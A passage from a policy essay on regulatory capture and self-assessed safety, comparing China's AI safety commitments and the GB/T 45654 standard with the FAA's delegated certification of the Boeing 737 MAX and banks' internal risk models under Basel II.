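The Alliance is hard to classify because the state created it. According to CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a group led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, founded the Alliance in October 2017. CAICT's president is also the Alliance's secretary-general. CSET adds that Chinese industry alliances help the Communist Party place officials and committees inside private companies, so officials can use an alliance to steer its members as well as to hear from them.

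Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models, tests other developers' models and helps set the standards for both. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that in July 2025 the laboratory published tests of 18 leading models for dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework behind those tests, so it has an interest in their reputation. In March 2026 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of a new TC260 working group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for security testing. None of the five represents a company in the group, but Zhou's laboratory develops models that the group's standards could cover.

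CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its February 2025 launch a pivotal moment for Chinese policy on frontier AI. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article based on their paper, noted that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly represented China in international talks. Its members, mainly CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the testing.

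### The AI Safety Commitments

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December of that year. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, along with subsidiaries or parents of two state-owned telephone groups, China Mobile and China Telecom. Each company made six promises:

1. To appoint a safety team and a responsible leader, and to manage risks throughout a model's development and use.
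2. To have specialists attack and test a model before releasing or updating it.
3. To protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks.
4. To secure the software and hardware on which its systems run.
5. To tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries.
6. To research the safety of new kinds of AI, such as agents and robots.

CnAISDA published a revised version in July 2025, with CAICT again in charge. The sixth promise no longer mentions agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". Companies instead promise to study how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, though the text defines neither term. A seventh promise covers international cooperation. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin also signed, bringing the total to 22. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round,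 whereas Concordia AI counted all the original signatories among the 22.

The first promise is the closest to the Seoul commitments, in which mainly Western developers agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Chinese signatories agree to "define realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) is looser still, and refers to baselines that fit a company's actual needs. Developers choose their own limits under both sets of commitments, but only the Seoul commitments include a promise, quoted by MLex (2025), to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. Under the Chinese commitments, a company whose model falls short of its baseline should have a procedure for handling the risk.

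Companies may not be responsible for this omission. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggested that red lines could have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. If so, the state's economic aims would explain the weaker text just as well as lobbying would.

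CAICT said it would promote compliance with the commitments through disclosure and testing. By July 2025 it had published short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry them out, but Concordia AI found the summaries generic, with little detail about individual companies. There is no known public check of whether a particular signatory has met its commitments. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul commitments, and AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled those.

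CAICT's safety benchmark could provide such a check. In February 2026 the academy extended it to deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. However, companies register for the assessments themselves, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and CAICT removes their names from the published results. The first results of 2026 covered only agents that run on users' own devices. Many of them did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks, but customers couldn't find out which ones. Officials at the industry ministry could presumably get the names from CAICT, so the anonymity limits public pressure more than it limits the state's knowledge.

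In August 2026, Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the model's skill at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay fits the promise to take "appropriate safety measures" with open-source models, but that promise left Z.ai to decide how long to wait and which precautions were enough.

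### How a company draft gains legal effect

Promises made through the Alliance have become law before. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge, which Singer describes as the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Technical standards give companies a more direct way to influence regulation, because officials can apply a standard without rewriting it as a law.

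The main example is GB/T 45654, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). It gained its force in four steps:

1. In July 2023 the government issued interim measures on generative AI, which made registration compulsory for public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people.
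2. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on how to judge the safety of such services.
3. In May 2024 TC260 turned this document into a draft national standard and asked for comments.
4. In April 2025 the government issued the final standard, which took effect on 1 November.

The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports registration, testing and evaluation, and it covers the same services as the 2023 measures. A company has to convince officials that its service is safe, and the standard defines what counts as safe for both, so few companies would risk a launch by using a different test.

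The standard lists 41 organisations as drafters, including 23 companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. The others are eight universities, four research institutes and six state bodies, among them the police research institute that now has a vice-chair in TC260's safety group. Eleven of the 17 companies that first signed the Alliance's commitments belong to business groups that also helped draft the standard. Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance signed the commitments but are not on the list of drafters.

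Most of the organisations listed as drafters of the standard were companies, but they didn't necessarily have the most influence. The first two listed are a state standards institute and the national cybersecurity emergency team. The standard also lists the individual drafters, but not their employers or the clauses they wrote, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer proposed a particular threshold or an official imposed it.

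### What the standard tests

An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content. The first is incitement to overthrow the state or the socialist system, and others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement. At least 90% of a model's answers must be free of all 31. The provider should compile at least 2,000 test questions, then have people grade the answers to at least 1,000 drawn at random and software grade the answers to another 1,000.

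In a separate test, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The harmless questions must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

With 1,000 questions, chance moves a 90% score by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious weakness is that the provider writes the questions. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The provider can devote the remaining 870 of the 2,000 to whichever risks it likes. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 15% of the required questions but only 2% of the extra ones, which the provider chose because its model does well on them. The overall failure rate is (0.15 × 1,130 + 0.02 ×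 870) / 2,000, or about 9.3%, so the model would probably pass, although it would fail if all the questions were as hard as the required ones.

Officials can defeat this tactic by asking their own questions, since the standard is also meant for supervisors and outside assessors. It directs them to some evidence that British and American testers rarely see. Assessors should examine at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and at least 96% should be acceptable. They should also check the records of where the data came from. A provider shouldn't use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

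These checks mostly cover what a model might say to the public. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or to escape human control. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service, for example through a chat window or a programming interface, so it doesn't clearly apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights, as Z.ai planned to do with GLM-5.3.

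In a note on CSET's English translation of the standard, the translators questioned whether officials could enforce its stricter demands, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

### Why power over companies does not prevent capture

One could argue that Chinese developers can't capture officials who can punish them, place Party committees inside them or keep their products off the market. The state does overrule companies. In 2026 it banned AI services from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Officials have also increasingly written political requirements into technical standards for generative AI, according to a report described in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026*. Developers have no commercial reason to want requirements such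 as tests of loyalty to socialism.

However, power over developers does not give officials technical knowledge. As with the EU's fines, the threat of punishment makes developers more truthful only about facts that officials might be able to check.

Chinese officials are well placed to check for forbidden content, because they decide what to forbid and can read a model's answers themselves. They are less able to test for loss of control or help with weapons, where even developers are unsure what the right test is. CAICT's AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), describes defences as still experimental and safety testing as increasingly difficult. But the state has its own scientists at CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and can find problems that companies would prefer not to disclose. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank found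 in 2025 that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the state has enough scientists to examine every leading model.

The rules on AI companions suggest that companies can influence details even when they lose on the main point. The final version included the ban for minors but dropped requirements that the industry would have struggled to meet at scale. This may have been a concession to lobbying or a sensible correction, since the companies that run these services know best which requirements are workable. Without a record of what the companies told the regulator and what the regulator could verify, both explanations remain possible.

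The idea of capture is also hard to apply to China because the state wants rapid growth in AI for its own reasons and owns some of the companies that sign the pledges and draft the standards. Singer noted that in early 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive to comment on the government's draft annual work report. If officials choose a lenient rule because they share the industry's goals, the decision may not fit Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, since the industry didn't cause it, but the public could be just as badly protected. A state can also overrule every company and still act against the public interest, for example by making chatbots conceal the state's failures.

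### New frameworks for frontier risks

Chinese officials have begun to pay more attention to the dangers that GB/T 45654 leaves out. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The framework isn't binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator has slowed its production of binding rules and instead keeps its influence through TC260's regular updates.

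Shanghai AI Laboratory helped present the framework and took part in the committee's work. One of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, praised the framework as a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website, according to China Daily. Someone of the same name helped draft GB/T 45654. A small circle of experts can thus write the standards, explain them to the public and build models that must meet them. This overlap makes the standards well informed, but it also creates the conditions for cultural capture, even when no company is involved.

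In September 2026, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, and the internet regulator warned of loss of control and biological risks from AI, Concordia AI reported that month. Standards drafters still have to turn these warnings into tests with thresholds. TC260 had invited outside experts to help draft the standards for implementing version 2.0, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. If companies again make up more than half of the drafting organisations, they will help decide how to measure a model's ability to escape control. Those measurements will be much harder for officials to check than a chatbot's answers about the Communist Party.

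## Aircraft makers certifying their own aircraft

American aviation has far more experience than AI with letting companies judge the safety of their own products. For more than 50 years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, has let manufacturers' employees make official findings on its behalf. Two crashes of a new Boeing aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, led to several investigations of this delegated certification. Investigators obtained company emails, test results and survey data, which studies of industry influence on AI policy lack, so they could compare what Boeing knew with what it told officials.

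### How the FAA delegates

An American manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. The manufacturer has to show compliance with the rules, and someone acting for the FAA has to find that it has done so. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit inside the company makes many of these findings. Its members represent the FAA, but they work for the manufacturer and depend on it for their careers.

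The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the present delegation system to 2005, when the FAA merged older schemes, widened the range of tasks it could delegate and let more companies take part. The change gave the agency less say over which individuals did the work. The FAA was supposed to delegate work on familiar, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. It still issues the type certificate and bears final responsibility for it.

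Delegation grew as aircraft became more complex. The FAA had limited staff, while manufacturers already employed the people who knew each product best. By 2018 four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, some of them possibly at entry level, and each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff. They had to audit Boeing's unit and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated.

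### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and it wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing's engineers compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

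At first MCAS was meant for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly when it flew slowly and came close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. The House committee's investigators reconstructed what Boeing's staff knew at each stage and what reached the FAA:

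| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not report the test, and no rule required it to |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. An ODA representative agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
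| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign |
| 2016 | An ODA representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not inform the FAA |

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The work it first kept and later gave to Boeing's unit included the safety documents on MCAS. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

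On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings after landing but didn't mention this remedy. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew, who counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before it forced the aircraft into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

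### Expertise, information and pressure

The FAA lacked some of the expertise it needed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some engineers in the oversight office had little experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The agency also had very few certification staff who specialised in how pilots interact with automated systems.

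This weakness affected the rules themselves. FAA guidance for test flights allowed a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and manufacturers designed aircraft around the same four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing assumed that a false activation would move it only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot took over. A pilot who needed 10 seconds, as Boeing's test pilot did, would face more than twice that movement. The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure, and research on airline pilots had found much longer delays. An independent official who followed the guidance could therefore have approved the same design.

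Boeing also did not submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, according to the inspector general's 2020 timeline, as reported by AINonline (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The FAA's failure to pass on what it knew made Boeing's withholding of information more dangerous.

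Even the documents Boeing submitted were hard to use. Many were revisions of papers for the previous 737, with the description of MCAS scattered among them. Important safety analyses arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The panel couldn't work out how anyone chose which items to show to FAA specialists, whereas some other countries have published criteria, such as how new or critical a feature is. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. If so, the agency had enough expertise to catch the problem and was held back more by missing information. Nobody can test the panel's judgement, but its members included people who do certification work for ten authorities.

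The evidence of pressure on Boeing's employees is also strong. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the ODA representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) reported that the inspector general found cases of engineers approving designs for the FAA that they had worked on themselves.

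Pressure doesn't fully explain why concerns about MCAS didn't reach the FAA, though. The representative who worried about faulty sensor data raised the matter with colleagues, but Boeing's procedures told representatives to try to solve problems inside the unit before involving the FAA's specialists. Nothing required them to pass on every concern, so an honest employee could follow the procedures and still leave the FAA uninformed. The House investigators documented four cases in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest, and acknowledged that not all of these cases broke FAA rules.

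In a report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". The term fits some of their evidence better than the rest. The certification engineers who had never heard of the more powerful MCAS were not favouring Boeing when they failed to question it. But in two other cases, involving the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the larger 787, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety.

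Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman reached a similar conclusion about the simulator tests the FAA later ran to decide whether the MAX could return to service. They found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the tests, which measured how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. By then the FAA knew what was wrong with MCAS and was under worldwide scrutiny, so ignorance can't explain why it let Boeing interfere.

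The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It found that the process gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an old aircraft and did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

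### The case for delegation

Flying in the United States became much safer during the two decades of growing delegation before the crashes. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had a single passenger fatality while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Delegation evidently did not prevent this improvement, but whether it helped is harder to show, because better training, maintenance and air traffic control could have produced the same result.

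The American figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the flights, so a worldwide figure is a fairer test of FAA-certified aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, which is still a very good record. Most aviation authorities delegate too, and the panel concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe, provided the regulator stays involved.

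The practical argument is stronger. If the FAA had made every finding itself, it might have needed as many people as Boeing's unit had, just to cover one manufacturer. That was more than thirty times the staff of the FAA's oversight office, and the agency would probably have had to hire many of them from Boeing. Even then, its own specialists could have missed serious faults. In 2013 the 787's new lithium batteries caught fire, and accident investigators found that Boeing had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fault in its safety assessment and that the FAA had missed the omission in its review.

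The FAA therefore had to choose which findings to make itself and which to delegate. Delegating a finding is safest when the company's interests are close to the public's. Boeing's interests usually were, because crashes do severe damage to a manufacturer's business. They diverged on pilot training, because requiring simulator sessions would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines and harder to sell. This gave Boeing's staff a reason to avoid calling MCAS a new function, and it gave the FAA a good reason to look closely at anything that might require more training.

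### Reform and Boeing's powers in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law made it illegal to put undue pressure on ODA members or give them work that conflicts with their certification duties. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The law also required the FAA to update its guidance on how pilots and automated systems interact, and it repealed parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the agency to delegate as much as possible.

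The FAA could already punish undue pressure, but the penalties were small. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The new law allows larger penalties. Other changes have been slow. The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is that the FAA update its rule on changed products, which let parts of the MAX meet older standards because the plane was a version of an existing aircraft.

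In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. Nobody died, and the cause was faulty assembly, not faulty design. The accident suggests that delegation is not the whole problem, because the FAA had taken over the final airworthiness checks on every MAX in 2019, so government inspectors, not Boeing's, had cleared that aircraft for delivery. A final check can easily miss a fault that is already hidden behind a wall panel.

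The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. It also began to return Boeing's certification powers. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reported that from September 2025 Boeing and the FAA performed the final checks on the MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks. They reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all the airworthiness certificates for both aircraft. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

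Alternating the checks was a sensible experiment because it compared Boeing's judgement with the FAA's on the same kind of aircraft. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and may become less strict now that it has ended. Two sets of inspectors can also agree because they miss the same faults.

These restored powers cover individual aircraft, not the approval of new designs. In October 2026 the FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, after years of delay, extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Boeing had customers waiting but could not deliver the aircraft without that approval.

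### How far the comparison with AI goes

Boeing made MCAS more powerful after describing it to the regulator. Similarly, an AI developer can keep training a model after giving government testers access to it. In both cases, the version that officials approve or examine may differ from the finished product in ways that matter for safety.

The rule on changed products resembles the exception in the EU's code of practice that exempts models "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones from outside testing. Both give companies a reason to describe something new as a small change. Boeing's staff wrote that they were doing this with MCAS. The AI Office could reduce the risk by deciding for itself which models are similar, or by listing in advance the changes that always require a new test.

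Like Boeing's representatives, a developer's safety team assesses a product that its employer wants to sell. But Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, and the law now protects them from pressure. Staff who write a model's safety report for the AI Office represent only the developer, so in this respect the AI Office has a weaker safeguard than the FAA had before the crashes.

Other differences make delegation riskier in AI. Aviation has detailed standards, developed over decades, so a company engineer who makes a finding for the FAA usually has an agreed test to apply. The four-second rule shows that such a standard can be wrong, but also that outsiders can find and correct the error. Many dangers of frontier models have no agreed test or threshold, so the company has to decide what counts as safe as well as whether its model qualifies. Boeing's engineers knew what they had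 designed MCAS to do, whereas AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

Aviation regulators also have a long record of accidents. Flight recorders and maintenance logs let investigators trace both MAX crashes to the same software within months, and regulators can compare accidents with millions of safe flights to work out how often things go wrong. Governments have no comparable data on AI. They often learn of incidents from the developers, and nobody knows how many uses of a model pass without harm. Governments also can't wait to build up such a record if the danger is a biological attack.

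The most important difference is that a manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it can sell an aircraft, whereas no AI developer needs approval from UK AISI, the American centre or the AI Office before a release. The manufacturer therefore has to keep answering the FAA's questions until the agency is satisfied. The FAA took almost five years to certify the first MAX after Boeing applied, while UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

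The FAA could also take back work it had delegated. When it stopped trusting Boeing's final checks, its own inspectors did them for six years on the MAX and three years on the 787, then began sharing the work with the company. A government AI safety body can do the same only if its staff already know how to run a developer's tests and have the computers and access to do so.

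## Banks calculating their own capital requirements

Bank supervisors also delegate judgements about safety to the companies they oversee. Since 2007, many large banks have estimated how likely their own borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital the law requires the banks to hold. Economists with access to supervisors' records have compared the estimates with later outcomes to measure how far a bank's expert judgement is biased in its own favour. AI policy has no comparable measurement.

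### Why the rules rely on banks' estimates

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Capital is the owners' own money, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with €100 million in loans and €8 million in capital can lose €8 million before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Owners usually want less capital than is good for the public, partly because deposit insurance and government rescues shift some of the losses to others, so governments set a minimum.

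The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on international standards that countries then write into their own laws. Its 1988 agreement sorted loans into a few broad classes and required capital of 8% for an ordinary loan to a company, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without having to hold more capital.

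The Basel Committee tried to fix this with Basel II. Its text, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), gave large banks the option of using their own risk estimates, subject to their supervisor's approval. The committee expected capital to follow risk more closely and banks to manage risk better. It wanted the overall level of capital to stay about the same, but also to reward banks for adopting the more advanced methods. Banks that used their own estimates thus expected to need somewhat less capital, and less still if the estimates were low.

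### How supervisors approve and check the models

A bank must show its supervisor that its models meet the many conditions in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based"). The bank sorts borrowers into at least seven grades, plus one for those already in default, and estimates the probability of default for each grade. Where data are scarce, it must estimate conservatively. At least once a year it must compare its estimates with actual defaults, and if defaults keep exceeding the estimates, it must raise them.

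German banks gave their supervisor a plan for moving their loans to the new system, usually within five years. They moved one portfolio at a time, such as loans to small companies, and only after the supervisor had approved the model for it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that a bank could get a model approved only after using it internally for at least three years. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisor didn't have enough staff to examine them all at once.

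### The formula for a corporate loan

The bank's estimates go into a formula that the committee wrote. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) derives it from a simple picture of lending, in which companies default partly because of their own troubles and partly because the whole economy is doing badly. In a large portfolio the individual troubles average out, so capital is mainly needed for a very bad year. Without an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital required per euro lent is:

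*K* = *LGD* × *N*[(*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)] − *PD* × *LGD*

- *PD* is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. The bank estimates it.
- *LGD*, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Banks on the simpler version of the system use a standard value, and those on the advanced version estimate it themselves.
- *R* measures how strongly the borrower's fortunes depend on the general economy. For large companies it is 0.12 + 0.12 × *e*^(−50 × *PD*), so it falls from 0.24 for the safest borrowers towards 0.12 for the riskiest.
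- *N* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and *G* is its inverse.
- 0.999 is the confidence level. Losses should exceed the bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average.

For a loan with a *PD* of 1% and an *LGD* of 45%, *R* is 0.193. *G*(0.01) is −2.326 and *G*(0.999) is 3.090, so the expression in square brackets is −1.079, and *N* of that is 0.140. If 1% of such borrowers default in an average year, then, about 14% would default in the very bad one. The bank would lose 45% of what it had lent to those who defaulted, or 6.3% of everything it had lent. The last term subtracts the 0.45% that the bank loses in an average year, which it should cover from its income and reserves. The remainder, about 5.9% of the loan, is the required capital.

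If the bank reports a *PD* of 0.5% for the same borrower, the requirement drops to about 4.2%. The table gives the results for four estimates. The last column includes the adjustment for a loan with two and a half years left, based on *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the Basel rules.

| Reported *PD* | Defaults in the very bad year | Capital, no adjustment | Capital, 2.5-year loan |
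|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 14.0% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| 2% | 19.0% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

Halving the estimate from 1% to 0.5% cuts required capital by 29% without the adjustment and by 25% with it. The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers, and halving the estimate from 0.5% to 0.25% cuts the unadjusted requirement by 34%. A bank that wants to save capital therefore gains most by setting its estimates too low for companies that already look safe, where a difference of a quarter of a percentage point is hard to dispute.

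The committee chose the high confidence level partly to allow for mistakes in banks' estimates. That margin works well if the mistakes go in both directions, but if most estimates are too low, banks use up the margin before a bad year arrives.

### German banks and the same borrower

Behn and colleagues used the slow German transition as an experiment. From 2008 to 2012, the 45 German banks that had chosen the new system had some loans under it and others still waiting for approval to move to it. The banks reported a *PD* for both groups, but it affected required capital only for the loans under the new system. Because a *PD* describes the company rather than the loan, two banks lending to the same company should report about the same figure.

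For the same company in the same year, banks reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate was used to calculate their capital requirements. At the typical estimate, this reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The comparison holds the borrower and the state of the economy constant. It also allows for differences between banks in each year, so a bank that was optimistic about all its customers could not produce the result.

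The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. On average, the banks estimated that 1.8% of the loans under the new system would default each year, but between 2.1% and 3.0% did. The banks had predicted more defaults among the loans still awaiting approval for the new system, yet fewer of those defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans under the new system if the formula had used actual default rates. The period included a severe recession, when honest forecasts could easily have been too low. But the estimates stayed too low through the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for their other loans were not too low.

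Banks may have moved unusual loans to the new system first, so the economists also looked only at loans already under it. Risk estimates for the same company were lower at banks with less capital to spare. Interest rates are further evidence that bankers had some idea of the real risk. Rates averaged 8.8% on loans under the new system and 7.9% on the others, even though the banks had reported the first group as safer.

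Bankers did not necessarily falsify their figures. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. A model may work well on past borrowers, but loan officers who know which features it scores well can favour new borrowers who have those features but also hidden weaknesses.

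The supervisor had approved the models that produced the worst forecasts. These models underestimated the overall level of risk, but they were better than the unapproved ones at telling weak corporate borrowers from strong ones, which is a good reason to approve a model.

### American estimates and falling capital

A wide spread in banks' risk estimates is poor evidence of bias by itself, because honest experts can disagree about the same borrower. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the estimates of nine large American banks for loans that several of them had made together. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently higher or lower than the rest. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

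In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied loans shared among several banks, looking for a pattern that honest disagreement would not produce. They found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The pattern remained after they adjusted for each bank's usual optimism or caution, so generally lenient models at poorly capitalised banks could not fully explain it. It was strongest for large, risky and opaque borrowers, for which a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

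Their second test compared banks' risk estimates with the interest rates on the loans. If poorly capitalised banks had reported low risk because they knew something reassuring about their borrowers, their estimates should have matched the interest rates at least as well as other banks' estimates did, but they matched less well. In a 2014 version of the study, Plosser and Santos found that estimates for whole portfolios differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's main reported capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

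Banks must also hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. To determine how much, a bank reports its value-at-risk, a daily loss that it expects to exceed only rarely. If it reports a 99% value-at-risk of $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, explains that required capital is the reported figure times a multiplier, which depends on how often losses exceeded the figure in the past year. If the multiplier is 3, a bank that reports $8 million instead of $10 million needs $24 million in capital instead of $30 million. If losses then exceed the reported figure too often and the multiplier rises to 4, the bank needs $32 million, but it has been able to hold less capital until then.

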